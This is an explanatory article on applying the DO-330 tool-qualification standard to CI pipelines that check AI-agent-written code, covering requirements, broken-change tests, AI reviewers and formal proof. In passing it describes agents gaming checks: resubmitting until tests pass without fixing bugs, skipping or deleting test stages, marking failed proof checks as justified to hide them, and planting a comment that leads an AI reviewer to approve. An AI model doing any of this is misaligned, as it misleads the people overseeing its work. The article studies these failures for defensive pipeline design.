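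A tool's service history, the record of how it performed in earlier use, can also support its qualification. The rules are equivalent to those for airborne software, where Pothon says it may be very difficult to obtain any credit for service history. He is more hopeful about tools, mainly for the step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 described earlier.

The quality of the record probably matters more than its length. If the company had compared the coverage tool's reports with a hand analysis on three projects and found no missed conditions, it would have some evidence that the tool rarely misses them. Ten years without complaints would be weaker evidence, because users who trust the reports have little reason to look for conditions that the tool wrongly marked as covered. EUROCAE's WG-117 SG-2, a working group on commercial and open-source software, plans a report on product service history for June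 2027, which may provide more guidance.

### Requalifying after a change

DO-330 distinguishes three situations in which an applicant wants to reuse a tool that it has already qualified.

In the simplest case, the version, operational requirements, environment and qualification data are all unchanged and the new project needs the same TQL or a lower one, so the applicant can reuse the earlier evidence. The operational requirements can change even when the tool does not. For example, if the company's next project uses a programming construct that the first one banned, the coverage tool has to handle something new.

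If only the environment has changed, for example because the company has upgraded its workstations, the user can handle the change without the developer. The user has to show that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the one engineers use, and review whether its own verification and validation still hold. For the coverage tool, the obvious step would be to rerun the tests on the new workstations. Pothon considers this provision probably the most important part of the rules on reuse, because it limits the analysis to work the user can do alone.

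When a qualified tool changes, the applicant must analyse the effects of the change and decide what to verify again. If the vendor's records show that a new version altered only the layout of the reports, the applicant might need to recheck only the layout. Without those records, it would have little basis for leaving out any of its tests. A team that qualified a CI pipeline would have to repeat this analysis every time it updated a component.

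The FAA applies similar rules to tools that applicants qualified under DO-178B. When such a tool or its environment changes, the applicant should do an impact analysis, and in many cases may continue with the old qualification process. But upgrading the airborne software to DO-178C does not by itself allow the applicant to declare an unmodified tool equivalent to one that satisfies DO-330.

### Who submits what

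The vendor gives its evidence to the applicant and normally doesn't deal with the authority about the project. The applicant submits the certification plan near the start, then a summary and configuration record at the end. At TQL-5, these can be the project's ordinary documents with tool information added. For higher levels, DO-330 calls for a separate plan, summary and configuration record for the tool.

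The applicant keeps most of the evidence, including the operational requirements, test cases and test results, and must show it to the FAA or EASA on request. An authority may therefore approve a project without reading any of the tests of the coverage tool. The FAA may choose not to take part in the liaison process. If so, the applicant can treat the liaison objectives as met once it has produced the required documents. EASA's corresponding paragraph has no such provision.

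Credit applies to one project only, so a company cannot buy a qualified tool and use it with no further work. Pothon notes that the project's own certification plan has to state the intention to use the tool. The evidence also depends on the project. The coverage tool's TQL follows from the credit the company claims, its requirements reflect the code the company writes, and its tests apply to the compiler and machines the company uses. All of these might differ at another company with the same version of the tool.

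The word "qualified" can cause confusion. The Forum warns that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, uses "qualification" to mean a level of quality that a tool must reach before anyone uses it. In civil aviation, a vendor cannot obtain a general certificate of that kind under DO-330, but it can offer evidence that later applicants can reuse. The supporting notes suggest separately packaging the parts that do not depend on the user for this purpose.

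### Whether the rules are still current

DO-330 and AC 20-115D, the FAA circular that recognises it, both appear to be current in December 2026. The FAA's online record lists the circular as active. The agency has been considering a successor, AC 20-115E, to accompany DO-395, a planned supplement to DO-178C on commercial and open-source software. The FAA (2025) described the successor as a potential revision, and in June 2026 the FAA (2026) still listed DO-395 as unfinished. That list included no work on a new edition of DO-178C or DO-330.

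In Europe, EUROCAE likewise lists its counterpart to DO-395 as a draft, although it had aimed to publish in June 2026. DO-330's European edition has had one correction, *ED-215 Corr 1* (2021), which fixed minor editorial errors. Some applicants can avoid DO-330, since both authorities still allow a company with established DO-178B processes to use them on new projects, including for tool qualification. Among other conditions, the company must have already used the processes for certified software at the same level or higher, and must not claim to satisfy DO-178C.

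## The case for qualifying a CI pipeline

When a team merges an agent's change because the CI pipeline passed, a tool has automated a check and nobody has verified its output. In avionics, the applicant would have to qualify that tool. The case for qualifying a CI pipeline is that somebody should show its results are reliable before anyone relies on them. Nobody appears to have published such a proposal for CI pipelines or agent-written code, so anyone making the case has to build it from DO-330's terms.

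### Adopting DO-330 in another field

DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (RTCA, 2011), lists automotive, space and electronic hardware among the fields that may use it. It defines a tool as a program, or a functional part of one, that helps to develop, test, analyse or modify another program. Its examples include test tools and modification management tools, and a CI pipeline contains both.

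A field that adopts DO-330 has to define its own criteria and levels. According to Pothon, an appendix to DO-330 offers the tool section of DO-278A as a model. DO-278A is the counterpart of DO-178C for ground-based air traffic systems, and their tool sections differ only slightly. Ground systems have numbered assurance levels instead of letters, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that their tools receive "approval credit" instead of certification credit. Formal adoption can also be brief, as when EASA lists DO-330's European edition among the documents it recognises. A payments company could do the same in its engineering policy, but no outside body would enforce the rules.

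The assessor Exida has already qualified a CI workflow as a tool, though under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, rather than DO-330. The qualification covers uses up to ISO 26262's highest grade. *Deterministic Construction Service* (Albertella, 2022) describes the workflow, which the software company Codethink uses to build critical components. The workflow builds the same software twice and compares the results bit by bit. If they differ, something uncontrolled has entered the process and engineers must find it. Codethink also injected faults to show that its safeguards worked. This case shows that automation and frequent change don't rule out qualification. But Exida qualified the workflow for building software reproducibly, and a pipeline that does so can still report a failed test as passed.

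### Classifying the parts of a pipeline

A pipeline is a chain of programs, and a team can classify each one separately. The table applies DO-178C's three criteria to the usual parts.

| Part | What could go wrong | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Test runner, when a person still reviews each change | It reports a failed test as passed | 3 |
| Test runner, when its pass justifies skipping code review | The same, with no reviewer left to notice | 2 |
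| Program that selects which tests to run | It leaves out the test that would have failed | 2 |
| AI reviewer that replaces the human one | It approves a faulty change | 3, on a literal reading |
| Build step | It compiles the code wrongly | 1, unless someone verifies the build |
| Automatic repair of failed checks | It puts a new fault in the code | 1, unless someone verifies the repair |
| Coding agent | It writes faulty code | 1, unless someone verifies the code |

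The first row describes how some payments companies already work. According to Stripe's *Minions*, people review every pull request that the company's unattended agents write, and Stripe later reported merging over 1,300 of them a week. *How Agent HAL has become a core part of how Checkout.com ships* describes a similar rule, where each agent-written change needs a named approver and nothing merges automatically. In both cases, the runner's pass records that the tests ran and gave the expected results. Neither company drops other work because of that pass, so criterion 3 applies.

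If the company stops reviewing changes that pass the tests, criterion 2 applies, even if the test runner stays the same. A reviewer may notice a password written to a log file or a feature that nobody requested, and most test suites check for neither. The company is therefore using the test results as evidence for more than the tests checked.

The boundary between these two criteria is disputed even in avionics. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust*, a 2024 paper on coverage tools, places any tool that measures MC/DC under criterion 2, which puts it at TQL-4. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, says that verification tools typically fall under criterion 3. A field that adopted DO-330 would need its own examples to settle the boundary.

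It would also need a rule for AI reviewers. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an agent that reviews and merges most of the 400 or more pull requests a week in one repository. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% are approved with no human reviewer. An agent like this replaces the human review, and the team doesn't use it to justify skipping any other step, so a literal reading puts it under criterion 3, the lightest. The team would still have to state what the agent must detect and then test whether it does, which is straightforward for passwords in log files but very hard for poor design.

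Stripe's pipeline illustrates two more rows of the table. Stripe runs only a selection of its more than three million tests on each change, and relies on the selector's output to justify skipping the rest. The pipeline also automatically applies ready-made repairs to many failures. Those repairs alter the product, but Stripe's reviewers can see them in the finished change, which could satisfy the exemption for verified output. Tests can also verify the build step, as long as the company ships the build it tested. If it recompiles the code for release, it would need something like Codethink's comparison to show that the two builds are identical.

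Some teams have removed people from the process. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives StrongDM's rules as "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* notes that StrongDM sells security software. If nothing else verified the code, the agent would fall under criterion 1 and would need TQL-1 for the most critical code. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so nobody can trace it to the written requirements that TQL-1 demands. Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, a workshop talk from the software company Wind River, concluded that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

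The case for qualification is therefore strongest if only the pipeline is qualified, not the agent. The agent is then like the unqualified code generator described earlier, and the pipeline is like the qualified checker. An agent allowed to edit the pipeline's settings could interfere with the checker. If an agent writes a function and its only test, one error could affect both. Qualifying the runner would not settle whether the tests cover everything the team claims about the code.

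### Setting the level for a payments service

Suppose a company runs a card-payment service and accepts agent-written changes under a rule like Checkout.com's. To qualify the part of its pipeline that runs the tests and reports the result, the company first needs a scale of consequences to replace software levels A to D.

| Level | Worst effect of a faulty change | Example | TQL if people still review | TQL if a pass replaces review |
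|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money goes to the wrong accounts and the company cannot recover it | Payout routing | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Many customers pay the wrong amount, but the company can refund them | Fee calculation | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| 3 | Payments fail or arrive late | Retry scheduling | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 4 | Customers or staff lose some convenience | Sales charts | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The two right-hand columns copy DO-178C's table for criteria 3 and 2. At the top of the scale, a fault can affect large sums. Stripe's code handles well over $1 trillion a year, or about $1.9 million a minute, so a fault that misdirected 1% of that money for an hour would affect about $1.1 million.

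Someone other than the author of a change should assign each component's level. A change takes the highest level of any component it could affect. If an agent edits a shared rounding function to tidy up a sales chart, the edit counts as level 1 because payout routing uses the same function.

### Writing the operational requirements

The company then states what it needs from the pipeline:

1. The pipeline shall run every test on the required list against the exact version of the code proposed for merging.
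2. It shall report a failure if any required test fails, skips or produces no result.
3. It shall report a crashed, frozen or interrupted test process as a failure.
4. If it repeats a failed test, it shall keep both results and withhold the pass until a person has examined the first.
5. It shall take the required list, the settings and the pass thresholds from the main copy of the code, never from the proposed change.
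6. It shall cancel a pass if anyone edits the change afterwards.
7. It shall reuse a stored result only if the code, the test and the environment are all identical.
8. It shall refuse to run if any of its components differs from the version on record.

The fifth requirement is that the agent must not control the checks. *Generation and Verification* (2026), a paper on coding assistants for safety-critical car software, gives the reason: "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check." The agent may still propose a new test, but a person must approve it before it becomes required.

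A correct test result can belong to the wrong version of the code. The sixth requirement addresses this problem, which Koch (2026) raises in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a proposal for controlling when agent work may advance. Koch also suggests a useful refinement of the second requirement. If someone with authority excuses a failed check, the record should show "waived" and never "pass".

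### Submitting deliberately broken changes

An engineer tests the requirements by submitting changes with known defects. Before each run, the engineer writes down the correct response.

| Change submitted | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Refunds pay out twice the proper amount | Failure, naming the refund test |
| The same fault, with a marker that makes the runner skip the refund test | Failure: required test skipped |
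| Code that ends the test process after 40 of 3,000 tests with status code zero | Failure: 2,960 results missing |
| Code that uses up the machine's memory during the tests | Failure: test process crashed |
| A fault that makes one test fail on its first run and pass on its second | No pass until a person has looked |
| The refund fault, with an edit that deletes the test stage from the settings | Failure, under the settings in the main copy |
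| A sound change that passes, followed by a one-line edit | Pass cancelled |
| The refund fault, added after the pipeline stored a pass for the earlier version | Failure: stored result not reused |
| A sound change, on a machine with a newer version of the test runner | Refusal to run |
| A sound change, on the recorded versions | Pass |

The third change works because the pipeline relies on the status code. If a process stops early and returns zero, the pipeline can show a green tick after running barely 1% of the tests. A pipeline that compares the number of results with the list of required tests will detect the early stop.

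The last change is needed because a pipeline that rejected everything would handle most of the others correctly. The engineer should also check the reason given for each rejection. If the pipeline rejected the skipped refund test only because of a formatting error, it would accept the same skipped test in a correctly formatted file.

Human programmers cause faults like these by accident, and many teams tolerate them because a colleague reads the change anyway. Agents make them more dangerous, because an agent that can resubmit until CI passes may eventually find a change that makes the test pass without fixing the bug. Stripe allows its agents at most two rounds of CI, mainly to save time and money, but the limit also gives them fewer chances to find such a change.

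### Checking that the requirements suit the job

The company also has to validate the requirements and the pipeline, to guard against failures like the one on 19 July 2024, when an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) found that a program called the Content Validator had wrongly passed the update. CrowdStrike had released the update partly because of "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator".

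CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the error to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The written definition of the update's format listed 21, and the validator checked updates against that definition, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software had never tried to read it. When a new update looked for a specific value there, the software read past the end of its data and crashed.

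The validator and the written definition both assumed 21 inputs, so testing one against the other would not have exposed the mismatch. Running an update the validator had passed on the real software would have revealed it, if the update used every field. CrowdStrike ran a stress test on real systems, but its test update accepted any value in the 21st field. DO-330's validation objectives would have required the company to try the validator in its working environment, but someone would still have had to think of the right test case. Afterwards, CrowdStrike added tests with a specific value in each field and began releasing updates in stages.

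The same lesson applies to the payments company. Its engineer should run the broken changes on the machines that control what merges, using real payment code. If some of that code is in a second language with a different test runner, the engineer may find that the list of required checks omits that language's tests.

### Recording versions and known problems

The company records the exact version of everything that could affect a result: the runner, its plug-ins, the programming language, the operating system image, the settings, the required list and the test data. Albertella's list of controlled inputs for Codethink's workflow is similar but adds the criteria for judging results and the instructions for running each step. An entry such as "latest version" is useless because it can refer to a different program the next day.

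Next, an engineer reads the published bug lists for each component. Suppose one listed bug can make the test runner lose results when two test files with the same name run at the same time. The second requirement should turn a lost result into a failure, but the engineer can add a broken change to make sure. If the pipeline doesn't catch it, the company can ban duplicate names or stop running those tests in parallel. This review is fairly easy for an open-source runner because its users usually report bugs in public, but a hosted CI service may disclose much less.

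### Deciding what ends the qualification

Some events should end the qualification until the company has checked its evidence again:

| Event | Work needed before the company relies on a pass again |
|---|---|
| A new version of the runner or a plug-in | Analyse the change and rerun the affected broken changes, or all of them if the records are poor |
| A move to new machines or a new operating system image | Rerun the broken changes there |
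| A new programming language or kind of test | Revise the requirements and add broken changes |
| A newly published bug in a component | Decide whether it affects any requirement |
| A wrong pass found in use | Find the cause and add a broken change that reproduces it |
| A wider claim, such as skipping review | Classify the pipeline again |
| An agent gains permission to edit the pipeline | Remove the permission, or show that the agent cannot alter a result |

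A pipeline has an advantage over most avionics tools because it can run its own qualification tests. The company could submit all ten changes automatically every night and after every upgrade, and block merging if any response was wrong. Codethink already does something similar when it upgrades a compiler, by rebuilding a known program and looking for unexpected differences. People would still have to read the bug lists and decide whether the requirements fit.

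The closest published attempt to apply DO-330 to AI agents is *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), which proposes these ending conditions for the documents that govern an agent. Such documents include system prompts and AGENTS.md files, which tell coding agents how to work in a particular repository. Zietsman accepts that aviation's rules break down for AI systems because the same input can produce different outputs, but the instructions are fixed text that someone can check before use. DO-330 requires the applicant to show that a qualification still holds after a change, and Zietsman wants whoever deploys an agent to carry the same burden. Each document would state the events, dates or failed assumptions that end its validity.

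Zietsman scored 34 such documents on seven principles, and none stated when it would expire. The average scores add up to about 2.6 out of 7. But AI models did the rating, using PromptQ, a framework that Zietsman designed and promotes in the paper. Zietsman acknowledges the circularity. The expiry finding is the most convincing, because a reader can check whether a document has an expiry condition without accepting the rest of the framework. The paper doesn't show that documents with such conditions lead to fewer failures.

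The qualification of the payments company's pipeline does not cover the coding agent's instructions. Changing them may produce better or worse code, but the pipeline has to check that code either way, so its qualification still stands. If the pipeline includes an AI reviewer, the reviewer's prompt is part of the tool, and changing it should trigger a new check, as Zietsman proposes.

Koch's proposal covers the pipeline more directly, although it doesn't build on DO-330. Each source of evidence has a list of the properties it may establish, and each piece of evidence lists the changes that would make it out of date. For example, a new AI model might invalidate an AI-assisted review but not a signed build record. Under Koch's rules, a test result also cannot count as a person's approval, which is close to the limit criterion 3 puts on a runner's credit. Koch has working reference code but no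 results from production use.

### What it would cost

Qualification at TQL-5 should be practical even for software companies that work fast and change their tools often. The company needs no records from the developers of its tools, and the 14 objectives largely correspond to the steps already described. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says that DO-330 "makes tool qualification look more daunting than it is". It also points out that companies can qualify tools they wrote themselves, which matters because most pipelines include some home-made scripts.

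Qualifying the pipeline could also take little work per change. If qualification and upkeep take 40 eight-hour days a year, that is about 17 seconds per change at Stripe's rate of 1,300 agent-written changes a week. A company with 20 changes a week would spend about 18 minutes on each, and might reasonably prefer to have someone read the test results instead.

This answer holds only while people keep reviewing the changes, and many companies want to stop. Vercel reports that average merge time in its repository fell from 29 hours to 10.9 after its agent took over most reviews. For code at levels 3 and 4 of the payments scale, the company could skip review and still need only TQL-5. At levels 1 and 2 it would need TQL-4, which requires the developer's requirements and tests for the whole tool. A typical pipeline combines a hosted service, an open-source runner and dozens of plug-ins, and no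 single developer has those records.

The alternatives described earlier for the static analyser offer limited help. Writing the missing requirements and tests might take the company longer than the reviews it hoped to avoid, and settling for TQL-5 would mean keeping the reviews. To build a service history, it would have to keep reviewing every change for a time and record what reviewers find in changes that passed.

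At 1,300 changes a week, the company would have a record of 5,000 changes in about four weeks. If reviewers found no serious faults in them, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 0.06% at 95% confidence, or about 40 faulty changes a year. That estimate assumes the reviewers read carefully. Checkout.com's article warns that the more a team trusts its agent, the easier it becomes to approve changes without careful review, and any faulty changes approved this way would be recorded as fault-free.

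Another difficulty is that no amount of evidence about the runner can show that its tests cover what reviewers look for. In the earlier avionics example, the static analyser checked for the same overflows as the tests it replaced, so its report bore directly on whether those tests were still needed. A runner qualified to TQL-4 would report test results faithfully, but its report would not reveal a password in a log file if no test looked for one. Before dropping review at levels 1 and 2, the company would have to list what its reviewers look for and show that some automated check covers each item.

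## The case for verifying each result instead of trusting the tool

A company that cannot qualify its pipeline can check the pipeline's output instead. DO-178C does not require qualification when someone verifies a tool's output, and avionics projects routinely rely on this.

For agent-written code, the company first has to choose whether to check the pipeline's pass or the agent's change. To check the pass, someone would have to confirm that every test gave the result the runner recorded, probably by running the tests again with a different program. That is a lot of work to establish fairly little. If the company can instead show by some other means that the change is right, it doesn't have to claim credit for the pass, so the pipeline doesn't need qualification.

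### Why compilers usually go unqualified

A compiler translates all the source code into the machine code that runs on the aircraft, so it could introduce an error anywhere in the program. An applicant who wanted credit for that translation at Level A would have to qualify the compiler to TQL-1. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, typical projects leave the compiler unqualified because system and software testing of the application verifies its output.

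Suppose a compiler error turns the "and" between the thrust reverser's throttle and lever conditions into an "or". Engineers then run their requirements-based tests on the compiled program. In the test where the throttle is at idle but the pilot has not pulled the lever, the reverser deploys and the test fails. The engineers wrote that test to check the programmer's work, but it also checks the compiler's work without extra testing. This works only if they test the same machine code that the aircraft will carry and take the expected results from the requirements, which the compiler doesn't affect.

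Tests only sample the possible inputs, so they could miss a compiler error that appears only at one untested altitude. Avionics teams accept that risk partly because they have other checks besides testing. At the higher software levels, reviewers compare the source code with its requirements before anyone compiles it.

A software team has less reason to treat a coding agent the same way, as an unqualified translator whose output the tests verify, because the agent's input is often a bug report a few sentences long, with no reviewed design behind it, and the tests may not be independent of the agent. Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026) warn in *PDD Kit*, a prototype from GitHub Next and Microsoft Research, that an agent's own tests tend to pass for the code it wrote, even when that code is not what the team meant. The team therefore needs a check that does not come from the agent. It could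 have a person read the change, run a second tool on it, or ask for a proof.

### Having a person read the change

Under DO-330, a tool has to do as well as the manual work it replaces, so a pipeline that replaces code review has to find as large a share of faults as reviewers do.

The best-known high figure comes from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in the 1970s. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites Fagan's result that inspection found 82% of the known defects in one released product. That total leaves out defects nobody found, so the true rate was probably lower. Fagan's process was also rigid and slow. Most teams now use a much lighter review, in which they also share knowledge and discuss alternative solutions.

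Lighter review appears to catch less. In an experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a change with two planted defects. Of these participants, 52 found a mishandled corner case and 50 found a missing "break" statement. Participants found the defect they saw first more often than the one they saw last, although the effect of position was unclear for one defect. Reviewing strangers' code in an online exercise differs from reviewing a colleague's work, but a tool would not have to be very good to match reviewers who miss about half the defects.

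Many agent-written changes don't get even that much attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular open-source projects:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| By automated agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 4% |

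A person took part in the recorded review of about one change in six. Some maintainers may have read a change without leaving a comment, so the real share could be higher. Of the comments people left, 28% gave the agent instructions and 65% assessed the change or dealt with the review process.

When people do review agents' code, they seem to put in slightly more effort than usual. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The extra rounds could mean that the code was worse or that reviewers trusted it less.

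Code written by AI agents may be no worse than code written by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs to the merged changes that introduced them. Agents' pull requests contained a bug-introducing commit less often than people's in all four quarters of the projects' development, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter. The comparison covers only changes that somebody decided to merge, and teams may give agents easier tasks.

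The main objection to reading every change is the volume. If each of Stripe's 1,300 weekly agent-written changes took 20 minutes to read properly, the reading would take about 433 hours, a full working week for eleven people. A large payments company can afford that, but the reading time grows with the size of the changes as well as their number. Lavaee and colleagues describe agents that deliver a whole feature in one session, often tens or hundreds of thousands of lines long. At one line every ten seconds, a change of 50,000 lines would take 139 hours to read. Lavaee and colleagues say that reviewers end up skimming and approving such changes. They give no measurements, but the low rate of human review in open-source projects fits that account.

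Skimming does not count as verification under DO-178C, so a company whose reviewers skim has neither verified the change nor qualified the pipeline.

### Having a second tool check the first

A second tool could read every change, however many there are. According to Pothon, the four conditions described earlier for letting a qualified tool check an unqualified one come from FAQ D.7 in DO-330's supporting notes. The table applies them to an AI reviewer that checks a coding agent's work.

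| Condition | How an AI reviewer could fall short |
|---|---|
| Coverage of every objective | It looks for bugs but never compares the change with written requirements |
| Suitable setup | Someone edits its prompt or switches it to another model |
| No common cause of error | The agent and the reviewer use the same model and misread the request in the same way |
| No interference with the checker | The agent writes a comment in the code that leads the reviewer to approve it |

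It is hard for one tool to cover every verification objective. DO-178C has six for source code alone: the code must comply with the low-level requirements, match the architecture, be verifiable, conform to coding standards, be traceable to the requirements, and be accurate and consistent. A coding-standard checker covers one of these, so other tools or people have to cover the rest.

The FAQ suggests ruling out a common cause through separate teams, separate development processes or dissimilar technical approaches. Two AI models from different companies have separate development teams, but they were probably trained on much of the same public code and may miss some of the same errors. A static analyser works differently from a language model, so an error in one is less likely to appear in the other.

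AI reviewers do find many bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a benchmark built from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. For each bug, the benchmark's developers found the change that introduced it, then gave an AI reviewer the code as it stood at that point. The reviewer could explore the code and run experiments before listing its findings in order of severity. The best reviewer's top five findings included the bug in 79.6% of cases where people had originally found it before merging and 64.2% of cases where they had found it only afterwards.

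The lower figure is arguably more impressive, because the AI reviewer caught nearly two thirds of the bugs that people found after merging, and those bugs had got past whatever checks the projects used. By DO-330's standard of comparison, such a reviewer might already be as dependable as light human review for finding ordinary bugs. But the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and the same paper concludes that people should stay involved because the reviewer missed more than 20% of them.

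Programmers also reject most of what AI reviewers propose. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. Over 95% of the AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked about testing and tried to understand the change. A team that replaced its human reviewers with AI agents might catch as many bugs but lose some of those other checks.

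FAQ D.7 assumes that the checker is qualified. As described earlier, experts disagreed about whether agreement between two unqualified tools would be enough. Under the FAQ, a company that adds a checker must qualify it instead of the pipeline, which helps only if the checker is easier to qualify. An AI reviewer probably isn't easier, since its developer cannot trace its behaviour to written requirements.

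### Having a small checker confirm a proof

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 work with one multiplication, no matter who found them or how. If a tool delivered a proof along with its output, a team could in principle trust the output by trusting only the program that checks the proof.

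Researchers have applied this idea to compilers for decades. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches. Developers can prove the whole compiler correct, as they did for CompCert, a C compiler. They can make the compiler add annotations to its output that let a separate program check a proof (proof-carrying code). Or they can run the compiler as usual and then prove that the particular output matches its input (translation validation).

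CompCert's developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies, and this single proof covers every program compiled with it. But such projects have tended to take several people several years, and each proof applies only to the compiler it was written for. When the team behind NASA's Copilot language experimented with CompCert, the compiler did not yet support many of the processors that Copilot's users had.

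Translation validation checks each compiled program against its source, so it does not require a proof that the compiler is correct. The compiler can have bugs as long as the validator rejects every wrong translation. But the team has to run the validator on every program, and again after every change.

Copilot, which is unrelated to the AI assistants of the same name, is a language for writing monitors, small programs that watch a vehicle and trigger an action when something goes wrong. Its compiler turns each monitor into C code. Scott and colleagues, including NASA staff and engineers at the software company Galois, built a validator called CopilotVerifier for that C code. Their running example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on if the average is below 18°C and off if it is above 21°C.

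The C program stores the five temperatures in five numbered slots, with a marker that indicates the oldest. At each step it overwrites the oldest temperature with the new one and moves the marker along. CopilotVerifier compares this program with the original description as follows:

1. **State the match.** The oldest temperature in the description should equal the number in the marked slot, the next oldest should equal the number in the following slot, and so on.
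2. **Check the start.** Both versions begin with five temperatures of 19.5°C, so they match.
3. **Check one step for all possible values.** The validator assumes that the two versions match but leaves the five temperatures unknown. It gives both versions the same unknown new temperature and writes formulas for what each will hold afterwards. A program called an SMT solver then searches for any temperatures that would make the two versions differ. If there are none, the match survives the step.
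4. **Check the actions.** The solver also searches for any case in which one version would switch the heating on or off and the other would not.

The versions match at the start, and every step preserves the match, so they match for as long as the thermostat runs.

Suppose the compiler left out the instruction that moves the marker, and the thermostat then reads 38.2°C followed by 5.9°C. After the first reading, the correct and faulty programs both calculate an average of 23.2°C and turn the heating off. The second reading should replace one of the original 19.5°C readings, giving an average of 20.5°C and no action. The faulty program overwrites the 38.2°C reading instead, calculates 16.8°C and turns the heating on. It would pass a test with only one reading. The validator would reject it at step 3, because the marked slot would no longer hold the oldest temperature.

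For the correct thermostat, the validator proves 44 statements: ten about matching values, 30 about the program never reading or writing outside its five slots, and four about the heating actions. The team also ran the validator on Copilot's own test examples and found several compiler bugs, including one that made the generated code give the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

The team finished the project in just under a year, and the validator has 1,854 lines of code. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous changes such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The safety argument for those flights also used randomised tests and memory measurements, because the proof did not cover the monitors' time and memory use.

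The validator is small partly because it relies on much larger programs. It uses the Clang compiler to translate the C code into a simpler form, the Crucible library to work out what that form means, and the SMT solver to check the formulas. A bug in any of these could make the validator accept a wrong translation. The validator examines the code with Clang's optimisations switched off, so a team that flies an optimised version has to trust Clang to optimise it correctly. For arithmetic with decimals, the validator by default confirms only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. It sometimes fails to prove that a correct program is correct, and the programmer then has to rewrite the monitor or state an extra assumption.

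Translation validation would suit some of the work that coding agents do. If an agent reorganises code without meaning to change its behaviour, or translates it into another language, the old code precisely describes what the new code should do, so the two can be compared. A request to "fix the discount on mixed-currency orders" includes no such description, so someone has to write one before the new code can be proved correct.

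### Proving code that an agent wrote

SPARK is a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. Programmers add contracts that state what must be true before a routine runs and what must be true when it finishes. SPARK's tools turn the code and its contracts into formulas and pass them to automatic provers. The basic goal is to prove that the program cannot fail with a run-time error, such as an overflow or a division by zero. A more ambitious goal is to prove that it satisfies its contracts.

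Most of the evidence on pairing SPARK tools with coding agents comes from AdaCore, which sells the tools. In *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), AdaCore product manager Tony Aiello describes asking an agent to translate C++ code into SPARK. The code was part of a US Air Force research system for cooperating drones. The agent first wrote requirements for the C++ version and tests that covered 98% of it. It then wrote about a thousand lines of SPARK and fixed them until both versions gave the same results.

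The agent then tried to prove that the new code had no run-time errors but failed. It also marked many of the failed checks as justified, which stops the tools from reporting them. Aiello spent a couple of weeks, on and off, helping the agent finish most of the proof. They broke up deeply nested loops and replaced general number types with types limited to the narrowest ranges they could justify from the requirements, the message specification and the C++ code.

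Some parts could not be proved because they were wrong. The C++ code could calculate that a sensor's view of the ground was almost infinitely wide, or had a negative width, and the agent had copied the mistake into SPARK. The tests could not have revealed it, because they treated the C++ version's answers as correct. This is the kind of common cause that FAQ D.7 warns about. The prover could expose the mistake because it checked the code against the rules of arithmetic and the stated ranges.

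AdaCore says that after Aiello wrote down what they had learned in an instruction file, the agent completed the same proof without help. Ochem (2026), AdaCore's chief product officer, reports another success in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*. Ochem had proved some memory routines seven years earlier, but the proofs no longer worked with the latest prover. An agent repaired them in about an hour, and Ochem had expected the job to take several days. In November 2026 AdaCore was promoting a product for this kind of work, GNAT Foundry, which its *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* describes as pairing AI-written code with SPARK proof and full requirements. These are demonstrations by a seller on examples it chose, and they give no failure rates. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, explored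 the same combination from outside the company, but with a model that is now old.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs cover the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs show the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, when they start from one of 239 specified entry points. They apply only to inputs under 64 MB and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library with such a proof could still return wrong answers.

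AdaCore argues that proof solves the problem of reading code, because people would carefully review only the contracts and the public parts and skim the rest for obvious problems. That could greatly reduce the reading, but any mistake in the contracts would then have little chance of being noticed.

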